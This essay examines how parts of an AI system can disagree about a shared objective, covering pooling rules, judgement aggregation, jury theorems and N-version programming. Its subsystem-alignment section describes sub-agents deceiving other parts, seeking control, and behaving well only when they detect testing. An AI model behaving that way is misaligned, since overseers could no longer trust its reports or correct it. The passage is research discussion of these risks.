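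Wolpert calls a part's private utility "factored" if any change the part makes to its own choice moves the private utility and the world utility in the same direction. When no part of a factored system can raise its private utility by changing only its own choice, no part can raise the world utility that way either, and vice versa. As in the timetable example, a joint change might still raise it. A system is always factored if every part's private utility is the world utility, but Wolpert reports that other private utilities have done better in many experiments, sometimes by orders of magnitude. One likely reason is that a single part's choice barely changes the world utility of a large system, so the part learns little from watching that utility.

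A control theory problem that Hans Witsenhausen described in 1968 shows how hard it is to design good rules for a team. Two controllers share an objective. The first sees a quantity exactly and can adjust it, with a penalty for larger adjustments. The second sees the adjusted quantity through noise and tries to cancel what is left. If one controller had all the information, the best rule would be linear. Witsenhausen showed that when the information is split, some nonlinear rules do better than any linear rule. The first controller's adjustment both changes the quantity and gives the second controller information about it. An action that looks wasteful to one part of an agent may therefore be another part's way of passing on information.

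Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed in 2002 that finding the best joint plan is intractable in general. They considered teams of two or more agents that act over a limited number of steps, each with a partial view of a changing environment. The problem is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Designers will usually have to accept rules that are good enough, and their systems will sometimes fail to coordinate. They can tell such a failure from a conflict of objectives by having the parts rank joint outcomes instead of their own actions. Both hospital modules, for example, would rank "right and right" first, even on a day when both chose left.

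### Different readings of one text

Language models provide some evidence of how often systems interpret the same text differently. Developers write model specifications, which set out how a model should behave, and use them in training and testing. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that models would answer differently. They sampled 150,000 pairs from a list of over 3,000 values that Claude models had expressed in real use, and had other models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflicted. They then wrote variants in which the user clearly favoured one value. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50 per cent of IT costs.

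Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer on both values, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever value divided the models more. Of 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 produced substantial divergence across most of them. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversations, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult. The models also did not all have the same specification.

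Five OpenAI models offer a closer comparison for a system with a shared objective, because the company trained them all to follow a single published specification. Three models from different companies judged whether their answers complied. The majority of the graders found fault with all five answers in 1.1 per cent of a random sample of requests, and in 5.1 per cent of requests on which the five models disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues take cases where all five answers fail as a sign of trouble in the specification, since five very different answers ought to include an acceptable one if any exists. But in about 95 per cent of the high-disagreement cases, at least one answer passed. Strong disagreement is therefore a useful guide to where to look for a contradiction in the specification, but only weak evidence that there is one.

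The graders are the closest match to the two hospital modules, because they had the same specification, the same answers and the same question. Each pair of graders agreed on between 67.5 and 76.8 per cent of 5,000 answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 found nothing false in the curriculum and passed it, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories was a failure of factual accuracy. More facts about the curriculum would not settle this, because the graders disagreed about what accuracy requires.

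Zhang and colleagues distinguish this kind of ambiguity from contradiction. A text is ambiguous if an answer can satisfy it on one reasonable interpretation and violate it on another. It is contradictory if every answer breaks some part of it. In their example of a contradiction, a user requests risky information with a plausible research purpose. Helping may breach the safety rules, while refusing may breach the instruction to assume good intentions.

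Some of the disagreement may come from the models' training or abilities rather than from the text. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, and add that a real defect in the text will cause no disagreement if all the models resolve it the same way. They therefore searched the text of OpenAI's specification directly. They split it into 405 rules, each with the conditions under which it applies, and used a language model to look for situations in which two rules of equal authority applied and no answer could satisfy both. The search produced 13 candidates, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. In one, a user asks a model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only the code. One rule requires the model to leave the rest of the text alone, and another requires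 the code to run.

Noise is another source of disagreement between models. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two responses a written principle favoured. Different models gave the same verdict 73 per cent of the time, but a single model repeating the task gave the same verdict only about 81 per cent of the time. One would therefore expect most of the disagreement even from running one model twice. The tasks differ from those of Zhang's graders, so one study's figure cannot be subtracted from the other's. But the result suggests putting each question to the same part several times before attributing a dispute to different readings.

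Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer a way to separate a part's own indecision from disagreement between parts. Let x be the probability that a given rater says a policy permits some case, and x̄ the average of x across all raters. Their disagreement score for the case is 4x̄(1 − x̄), which runs from 0 to 1. It is the sum of two terms:

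- the average of 4x(1 − x) across raters, which measures how undecided each rater is;
- four times the variance of x across raters, which measures how far they differ from one another.

Suppose a patient leaves the hospital free of symptoms and relapses six months later, and each module gives the probability that he counts as cured. If the discharge module is certain that he does and the follow-up module is certain that he does not, x̄ is 0.5 and the score is 1, all from the second term (disagreement). If each module gives a probability of 0.5, the score is again 1, but all from the first term (indecision). With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.96, of which 0.6 is indecision and 0.36 is disagreement. The modules hold clearly different readings only in the first case. The scores depend on which cases and raters one chooses, so they are better for comparing two wordings of an instruction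 than for rating one wording by itself.

If ambiguous wording is causing the dispute, clearer wording should reduce it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested two remedies borrowed from law. The first was to revise a rule repeatedly until a panel of models agreed more about how it applied, and the second was to tell the models which method of interpretation to use. Both made the panel's judgements significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from real conversations. However, the panel could still have agreed on a reading that the rule's writers did not intend.

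### A damaged copy of the objective

A damaged module once represented the objective as the others do, until something changed its copy, whereas a module with a different reading learned it that way. The program that sorted photographs by brightness was not damaged. It had kept exactly what it learned, so restoring it from a backup would have restored the same mistake.

If a fault reverses the sign in one module's copy of the objective, sharing evidence will not repair it. More accurate forecasts would only help that module find plans that cure fewer people. Designers can check for this fault directly by comparing the module's copy with the original, which they need to keep where the same fault cannot alter it.

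This is easiest when the objective is an explicit formula stored in one place. If a module has learned its objective, engineers may be unable to find which part of its memory contains the sign. They can still compare the whole module with an earlier version, but if it has kept learning, they will find many differences, most of them probably harmless. They would then have to run both versions on the same set of cases. Plan W would be a good case to include, because a module with an undamaged version of either reading would rank it last.

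### Parts with goals of their own

Designers often give a part a smaller goal because it cannot handle the whole objective. For example, they might give the discharge module the goal of freeing beds, on the assumption that free beds allow the hospital to cure more patients. That goal is not factored in Wolpert's sense, because switching from plan X to plan W frees more beds but reduces cures from 90 to 30 under reading A and from 20 to 10 under reading B.

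Demski and Garrabrant call the general problem subsystem alignment. They imagine an agent that wants to save the world, decides it needs money, and starts a sub-agent that wants only money. The sub-agent might propose plans that look like ordinary ways of making money but would destroy the world to make more. The agent could give the sub-agent its full objective, but then the sub-agent would face the whole problem instead of a smaller part of it. The agent would have to tell the sub-agent to do a task without in effect telling it to "convince me that you have done it".

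An essay version of their work, published by MIRI, the research institute where they worked, illustrates the conflict with a deliberately simple agent made of two subsystems. The epistemic subsystem aims for accurate beliefs, and the instrumental one relies on them to measure its progress towards its goal. If the instrumental one becomes much more capable than its partner, deceiving the epistemic one may be easier than improving the world. In the hospital, a planning module could do this by discouraging tests that might reveal symptoms. The essay concludes that a design should not depend on its parts being about equally powerful.

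An epistemic subsystem with too much power could also cause problems. In the online discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), Garrabrant explained that a subsystem whose only goal was an accurate map of the world might introduce small errors that led the rest of the agent to give it more control. It could then use that control to make the world easier to predict. Such a forecasting module might favour a treatment with reliably poor results over one with better but more variable ones.

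Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the same discussion that the argument assumes the subagents have long-term goals. When he writes a blog post, he aims to write a good post and rarely thinks about his wider goals, but he does not sacrifice everything else to improve it. A part could likewise pursue its goal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only familiar strategies. Shah also thought the epistemic subsystem was easy to deceive mainly because it could not see what the agent was doing.

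Garrabrant partly conceded this in his reply to another reader. He called the scenario of the overpowerful epistemic subsystem "pretty unrealistic" and thought a system was much more likely to go wrong in a direction its programmers had not built in. David Manheim, in a comment that bears more directly on Shah's proposal, argued that the difficulty comes from being unable to give the subsystem the full objective, whether the subsystem is clever or simple. Both points seem right. If the discharge module can only choose from an approved list of plans, it cannot empty the wards by some method nobody thought of. But it may still choose X over Y to free beds, when Y would have cured more patients. Limits like Shah's reduce the harm a local goal can do, but they don't remove the disagreement.

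Testing for a local goal is also harder when nobody chose it. A program that acquired its goal during a search, like the one that kneaded dough, could behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Demski and Garrabrant describe the worst case. Suppose a safe program prints 1 forever, and a dangerous one prints 1 for a long time and then 0. The time needed to be sure that an arbitrary program of length L is safe just by watching it grows faster than any computable function of L. Offering plan W to the discharge module can therefore expose a local goal, but a module that rejects the plan may still have one.

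People seem to have a version of this problem too. Kaj Sotala, who has written a series of essays on the mind as a collection of subagents, explains weakness of will as a disagreement among them. Someone may say she knows she should give up a habit and still not do it. On Sotala's account, she keeps the habit because only some of her subsystems believe that stopping would be a good idea. He describes this as a difference in belief rather than a clash of goals. If he is right, she may be able to change the habit by finding out what the unconvinced subsystems expect to happen if she stops, and testing whether it does.

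## Pooling beliefs and voting on judgements

The parts of a system may still disagree after exchanging all the evidence they can. The system has to act as a whole, so it needs a rule for combining their estimates into one. Combining probabilities is called pooling. Yes-or-no judgements can be combined by majority vote, but the resulting judgements may contradict each other.

### Three pooling rules

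Suppose the discharge module gives a patient a 0.9 probability of recovery and the follow-up module gives him 0.5. Linear pooling takes a weighted average:

P(o) = w₁P₁(o) + w₂P₂(o).

Here o is an outcome, P₁ and P₂ are the modules' probabilities, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are fixed and non-negative and add up to 1. With equal weights, the pooled probability of recovery is 0.7.

Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted geometric mean and rescales it:

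P(o) = c × P₁(o)^w₁ × P₂(o)^w₂,

where c makes the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. With equal weights, recovery gets √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.671 and no recovery gets √(0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.224. Dividing 0.671 by the sum of the two gives 0.75. The calculation is easier in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. The modules' odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, and the geometric mean of 9 and 1 is 3, so the pooled odds are 3 to 1. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) notes that one can interpret this as averaging the parts' evidence.

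Averaging is wrong if each module has evidence the other lacks. Suppose both started from a common prior of 0.5 and then saw independent evidence, meaning that among patients who recover, and among those who do not, one module's evidence says nothing about the other's. The discharge module's evidence must have favoured recovery by 9 to 1, and the follow-up module's must have been neutral. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, the combined odds are 9 to 1 and the probability is 0.9. The general formula for two parts is

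P(o) = c × P₁(o) × P₂(o) / p(o),

where p is the common prior. Dividing by p(o) stops the prior from counting twice.

The combined estimate depends heavily on the prior. If the prior had been 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, the follow-up module's report of 0.5 would no longer be neutral, because its evidence would have quadrupled the odds. The discharge module's evidence would have multiplied them by 36. Together they would raise the odds to 36 to 1, a probability of about 0.97, higher than either module's own estimate.

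| Estimates | Linear pooling | Logarithmic pooling | Bayes' rule, prior 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 and 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, match each rule to a different situation. Logarithmic pooling suits parts that have the same information but interpret it differently. If two such parts both assign a probability of 0.9, the system has no reason to believe anything else. The Bayesian rule, which they call multiplicative pooling, suits parts that share only background knowledge and each have their own evidence. If two of these parts both assign 0.9, the system should be more confident than either. Linear pooling can be justified as a fair compromise but, in their view, not as a way of using evidence.

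Many systems fall between these cases. If both modules relied partly on the same discharge records, multiplying their odds would count those records twice. *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* works out the best weights for a linear pool when group members have a common prior but different data, and the data are not independent. A more general solution, supra-Bayesian pooling, treats the reports themselves as evidence. The system estimates how probable this combination of reports would be if the patient were going to recover, and if he were not. This can handle any overlap between the modules, but it requires a probability for every combination of reports in every possible situation. Dietrich and List say it is unclear where such a detailed model could come from.

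The last row of the table shows that a very confident module has much more influence under logarithmic pooling than under linear pooling. If a module gives an outcome a probability of exactly 0, the logarithmic pool does too, whatever probabilities the other modules give it. This much influence is useful if the module has excellent evidence but dangerous if it has malfunctioned.

The same rules apply to credences in readings of the objective. Suppose the discharge module has a credence of 0.6 in reading A and the follow-up module has 0.3. Linear pooling gives 0.45, the figure in the original hospital example, and logarithmic pooling gives almost the same. But if both modules started at 0.5 and then updated on independent evidence about what the managers meant, Bayes' rule gives 0.39. If a patient counts equally under both readings, plan X has the highest expected score when the credence in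 A is 0.45, and plan Y has the highest when it is 0.39, so the choice of pooling rule can determine the treatment.

### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose both modules now receive the result of a blood test. Both put the probability of this result at 60 per cent for patients who go on to recover and 20 per cent for those who don't, so it triples the odds of recovery. The system can update each module's estimate and then pool the two, or pool them first and then update the pooled estimate.

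With logarithmic pooling, it makes no difference whether updating comes before or after pooling. Updating first raises the two odds to 27 to 1 and 3 to 1, and their geometric mean is 9 to 1. Pooling first gives 3 to 1, which the test result raises to 9 to 1. The order does matter with linear pooling, where updating first gives a probability of 0.857 and pooling first gives 0.875.

Statisticians call a rule externally Bayesian if the order never matters in this way. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions only the logarithmic pool has this property. Without these conditions, a more general rule, in which the weights depend systematically on the parts' reports, can have it too.

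The order of pooling and updating matters for linear pooling because pooling first effectively changes each module's weight. Before the test result arrived, the discharge module assigned it a probability of 0.56 and the follow-up module assigned it 0.40. Updating the pooled estimate has the same effect as updating each module separately and then pooling them with the discharge module's weight raised from 0.5 to 0.58, because that module predicted the result better. In a logarithmic pool with fixed weights, the weights stay the same however well each module predicts.

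Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Consensus in Motion* that linear pooling gives the same answer whether the parts pool before or after learning something, if they already agree on the probability of what they are about to learn. This condition is hard to meet in the hospital. If the modules agree on how often the test result occurs in each group of patients, they can give the result the same probability only if they already agree on the patient's chance of recovery, and then there is nothing to pool. The theorem is more useful when parts disagree about what the evidence means.

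### Merging outcomes

Linear pooling has a different advantage. Suppose the modules consider three outcomes for another patient.

| | Full recovery | Partial recovery | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge module | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Follow-up module | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear pool | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.15 |

Both modules give a probability of 0.9 to at least a partial recovery. If the system merges the two kinds of recovery before pooling, both rules give 0.9. If it pools first and merges afterwards, linear pooling still gives 0.9, but logarithmic pooling gives 0.85, even though both modules gave 0.9. McConway proved in 1981 that a rule gives the same result in either order only if the pooled probability of each event depends solely on the parts' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List explain that, with three or more outcomes, the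 only such rules that also preserve unanimous opinions are linear.

This can affect an uncertain objective. If designers split reading B into two versions, one that relies on a clinic visit after a year and one that relies on a telephone call, logarithmic pooling may change the system's credence in reading A even though no module's credence in A has changed.

Respecting merging can also waste information. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a Mr X who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers to the second question show that he should give all the weight to one professor. If he had merged the outcomes and asked only about the residence, he would not have learned this.

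Unless it copies one part's beliefs, no pooling formula can give the same result both when outcomes are merged before pooling rather than after and when the parts update on evidence before pooling rather than after. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports the objection that this need not be a concern, because a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and need not behave like one person's. That is a reasonable defence of a committee's report, but it is less convincing for a single agent, which has to act on the pooled probabilities and revise them as though they were its own.

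For a system that keeps learning, the order of pooling and updating matters more than the list of outcomes, which its designers can settle once. New evidence will keep arriving, and the system's conclusions should not depend on whether it pools before or after updating. Logarithmic pooling gives the same result either way when the new evidence reaches every part. A system that uses linear pooling can keep the parts' estimates separate, update them all and pool again each time it has to act, though its weights will then stay fixed unless somebody adjusts them.

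Some AI systems already use logarithmic pooling in effect. Most neural networks that choose among options end by scoring each option and converting the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* that adding together the scores of several components at this stage corresponds to logarithmic pooling. More exactly, a weighted average of the scores gives the logarithmic pool of the components' probabilities, while a plain sum multiplies those probabilities together, as the Bayesian rule does when the prior is uniform. The choice between averaging and summing in the last layer therefore carries an assumption about whether the components have separate evidence.

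*LLM-Prior* (2025) uses logarithmic pooling to combine probabilities from several language-model agents, partly because updating before pooling gives the same result as updating afterward. But each agent works from its own local context. If those contexts contain different evidence, Dietrich and List's argument suggests that averaging the agents' probabilities will leave the system less confident than it should be.

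### The discursive dilemma

A system may also need yes-or-no answers, for example to decide whether to count a patient as cured. Suppose the managers count a patient as cured only if he recovered and the treatment caused his recovery, which stops the hospital from filling its wards with people who have colds. Three modules judge one case.

| | The patient recovered | The treatment caused it | We cured the patient |
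|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge module | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pharmacy module | Yes | No | No |
| Follow-up module | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The pharmacy module judges that the patient recovered, but not because of the treatment. The follow-up module judges that the treatment caused the patient's improvement, but that he did not recover. All three modules apply the definition correctly. Yet if the system takes a majority vote on each statement, it concludes that the patient recovered, that the treatment caused it and that the hospital did not cure him.

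Legal scholars discovered this problem in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Most judges can agree that the contract was valid, and most can agree that he broke it, while most still find him not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma. They point out that it can also arise when the votes happen at different times. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and find in September that most members oppose cutting other spending. A system that settles questions about its objective one at a time could likewise end up with answers that contradict each other.

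### List and Pettit's theorem

The problem is not peculiar to majority voting. List and Pettit consider any group of two or more members who judge at least two basic statements, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that claim. They ask for a voting rule that meets three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of judgements, provided each member's own judgements are rational.
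- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the members swap judgements with one another, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- Systematicity: the verdict on a statement depends only on the votes on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The collective judgements must also be rational in the same sense as the members'. They must be complete, so the group accepts either a statement or its negation; consistent, so it never accepts both; and deductively closed, so it accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted. The theorem is that no rule satisfies all these requirements.

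For three modules, the table is enough to prove the result. Two modules accept "the patient recovered", two accept "the treatment caused it" and two accept "we did not cure the patient". By anonymity and systematicity, the system must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "we cured the patient", which implies that the patient recovered, a statement it did not accept. The proof for larger groups uses a similar table. The result therefore also rules out requiring a two-thirds majority or unanimity.

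Replacing yes-or-no judgements with numbers does not always prevent inconsistency. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give three experts' forecasts of output per worker, the number of workers and GDP, where GDP must equal the product of the other two. Each expert's figures are consistent. But the median forecasts of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, while the median forecast of GDP is €2,900 billion. The average forecasts are inconsistent too. Dietrich and List prove a related impossibility theorem for any problem in which three or more such quantities constrain one another.

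### What each way out costs

If the modules voted on the premises in the hospital's case, the system would accept that the patient recovered and that the treatment caused it, and infer that the hospital cured him. This gives up systematicity, because the modules' votes on the conclusion no longer count. The system gets a consistent account that includes reasons for its conclusion, but it may reach a conclusion that every module rejects. List and Pettit describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each will support the sacrifice if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but a vote on the premises approves it because each premise passes two to one.

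Someone also has to decide which statements are the premises, and there may be no neutral way to do so. If a module is surer that the hospital did not cure the patient than it is about the cause of his recovery, it could reason backwards from the conclusion. Voting on premises also rewards dishonest reports. If the pharmacy module falsely reported that the patient had not recovered, the premise that he had recovered would be rejected, and the system would reach the conclusion the module believes. Dietrich and List show that a rule that accepts every consistent set of judgements as input can prevent such manipulation only if the verdict on each issue depends solely on the judgements about that issue. Premise voting does not meet this condition. The risk of manipulation is greatest if a part has a local goal.

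Premise voting has an advantage for a system that learns. Dietrich and List (2024) prove in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation* that when the statements are connected in non-trivial ways, no voting rule with standard properties gives the same result whether the members revise their judgements before or after the vote. Premise-based rules can give the same result either way if the system also revises its judgements by way of the premises.

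If the modules vote only on the conclusion, the system adopts the majority verdict that the hospital did not cure the patient. It avoids contradiction by having no collective view on the premises, but then it cannot tell whether the patient failed to recover or recovered without the treatment. It may need to know which before it orders more of the drug. If it tries to settle this by rejecting a premise, the votes give it no reason to reject one rather than the other.

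The system could instead stop treating its parts equally and adopt the discharge module's judgements whenever the modules conflict. It would then be as consistent as that module, but it would also inherit the module's mistakes, which the other modules could no longer correct. A milder arrangement lets one module decide only when majority votes produce a contradiction. List and Pettit compare this to a company whose directors settle such conflicts unless the shareholders revolt.

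Two less drastic options are available, but neither is dependable. Majority voting avoids contradictions if an odd number of parts can be ordered so that the supporters of each statement are all at one end. For instance, if the follow-up module had rejected both premises, the majority would have shared the pharmacy module's views. Nothing guarantees that the parts can be ordered this way. The system could also accept a statement only with a large majority and otherwise leave the question open. With three statements, a threshold of more than two thirds prevents contradictions, but three modules can pass it only by being unanimous, and in this case the system would reach no view on any of the statements.

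Pooling probabilities avoids the dilemma while still counting every module's judgements. If each module is certain of its judgements, equal-weight linear pooling gives a probability of 2/3 that the patient recovered, 2/3 that the treatment caused it and 1/3 that both are true. These figures are consistent, since two claims can each be likely even if it is unlikely that both are true. Gordienko and colleagues show that a rule for pooling probabilities, unlike one for yes-or-no judgements, can treat each statement separately and preserve unanimous certainty without making one member a dictator.

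Pooling probabilities does not give the system a verdict. If it accepts every statement with a probability above one half, it will accept both premises and reject the conclusion, so the contradiction returns. Rounding can also limit the choice of pooling rules. Dietrich and List report that if probabilities can take only a limited set of values, such as tenths, under certain conditions the only rules that pool each event separately and preserve unanimity are dictatorships.

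A system choosing between treatment plans should pool its modules' credences and leave them as probabilities until it has chosen, because it can calculate expected utility from probabilities without reaching a verdict. When it has to record whether it cured a particular patient, voting on the premises is the better method in this example, because the managers' definition already specifies them. If the definition itself is in dispute, the modules have no agreed premises to vote on, and the system will have to keep a credence in each definition.

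## When the parts make the same mistake

Voting and pooling help most when a system's parts make different mistakes, because the parts that are right can then outweigh those that are wrong. Suppose three modules of the hospital system each judge which of two readings of "cured" is correct, and each is right with probability 0.8. The benefit of a majority vote depends on how often the modules are wrong at the same time.

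### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic result on majority voting in 1785. In his setup, an odd number of voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. Their errors are independent, so whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. The majority of a larger group is then more likely to be right than the majority of a smaller one, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

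A majority of three is right if all three voters are right or exactly two are. With p = 0.8, the probability is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

Five such modules would have a correct majority with probability 0.942, and eleven with probability 0.988. If p is below one half, adding modules makes a correct majority less likely. Three modules that are each right with probability 0.4 have a correct majority with probability 0.352.

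### Adding a shared error

Suppose again that the modules all learned what "cured" means from the same discharge records, and that there is a probability of 0.1 that these records mislead every one of them. To keep each module's overall accuracy at 0.8, assume that it is right with probability 8/9 when the records are sound, since 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. Anyone who tested the modules one at a time would find them exactly as accurate as before. But the probability of a correct majority is now

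0.9 × [(8/9)³ + 3 × (8/9)² × (1/9)] ≈ 0.9 × 0.966 ≈ 0.869.

No number of modules can lift this above 0.9, because in the remaining tenth of cases they are all wrong together.

| | Independent errors | With the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| One module is right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A majority of 3 is right | 0.896 | 0.869 |
| A majority of 5 is right | 0.942 | 0.890 |
| A majority of 11 is right | 0.988 | 0.8995 |
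| Three modules are right, if they all agree | 0.985 | 0.862 |
| The majority is right, if three modules split 2–1 | 0.8 | 0.889 |
| Wrong verdicts of three modules that are unanimous | 8% | 77% |

The shared error makes three modules only slightly less accurate, but it changes what their agreement indicates. A unanimous verdict is almost certainly right if the errors are independent, but with the shared error it is slightly less reliable than a split one, because a split shows that the records have not misled every module. Unanimity among three modules raises the probability that the records are misleading from 0.1 to about 0.14, and among eleven to 0.29.

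The last row matters most for a system that looks for its errors by checking where its parts disagree. An alarm that sounded at every disagreement would miss 8 per cent of wrong verdicts if the errors were independent, but 77 per cent with the shared error. The example is extreme in one respect, since a real common cause may mislead all but one of the modules. The majority would then still be wrong, but the dissenting module would set off the alarm.

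Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that real voters "notoriously" violate the independence condition. They prove a different jury theorem, in which large groups are better than small ones but remain fallible, as in the right-hand column of the table. In *Jury Theorems*, they argue that there is a fundamental tension between independence and competence. The hospital example shows how it can arise. If we consider the cases where the records are misleading separately from those where they are not, the modules' errors are independent within each group. But the competence condition then fails, because each module is right with probability 0 when the records are misleading. Better records would raise the ceiling of 0.9, but adding more modules would not.

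### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers had a practical reason to test how common shared errors are. In N-version programming, several people write separate programs from one specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority output. Early advocates of this method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to check simulated radar readings against fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass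 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of inputs. To find out whether the failures were independent, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, then under independence the probability that no program fails on a given input is

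P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability P₁ that exactly one program fails follows the same way, and 1 − P₀ − P₁ is the probability that two or more fail together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives the resulting prediction as 127 joint failures in a million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above that. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

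About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle could be 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities, so a common teacher is an unlikely explanation. Knight and Leveson also thought that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity in the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder and lead different people to the same mistake. If so, parts of a system can share errors without having learned from the same data. For example, two hospital modules with separate records might both make mistakes about a patient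 whose illness comes and goes.

Voting still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, gave an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a majority of three, a reduction by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, a majority of three would have failed only about once in a million inputs, a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

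Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. These critics blamed the result on a casual classroom process and said that their own experiments, run to stricter rules, had found hardly any identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered that none of those experiments had tested for independence. Counting identical faults did not test it, because in Knight and Leveson's data, faults in unrelated parts of two programs had often made both fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the critics' own, that had reached the same conclusion they had. They seem to have had the stronger argument on independence. It remained unclear whether stricter development would reduce shared failures, because nobody had compared the two methods on the same problem.

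Testing has a further limit when failures must be extremely rare. Knight and Leveson note that American aviation rules are taken to allow a critical system no more than one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that parts fail independently when failure rates must be this low. Engineers would have to test for far longer than any aircraft flies to see enough joint failures to check that assumption.

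### Programs written by AI systems

Language models have made this experiment easier to repeat. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs. There were 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common fault was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

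Voting reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for one program to 131 for three, and Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful strategy. However, one very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for more than half of the single programs' failures. Without it, the average for single programs falls to about 173, not far above the figure for three. Leaving out the worst of the 1986 programs in the same way gives an average of about 358, roughly ten times the failure rate of a majority of three of those programs. Voting among the AI-written programs protected well against one bad program but much less against the faults that many of them shared. No group of three failed on more than 419 inputs, but over 5,000 of the 17,296 possible groups failed on at least one.

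Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered many more problems. They had twelve language models solve 224 programming tasks in five programming languages, and kept only solutions that passed three basic tests. They then compared the reliability each group gained from voting with what it would have gained if its members had failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43 per cent of the gain expected from independent failures, and groups of five achieved 44 per cent. When one model wrote all the solutions in a group, the figures were 27 and 24 per cent.

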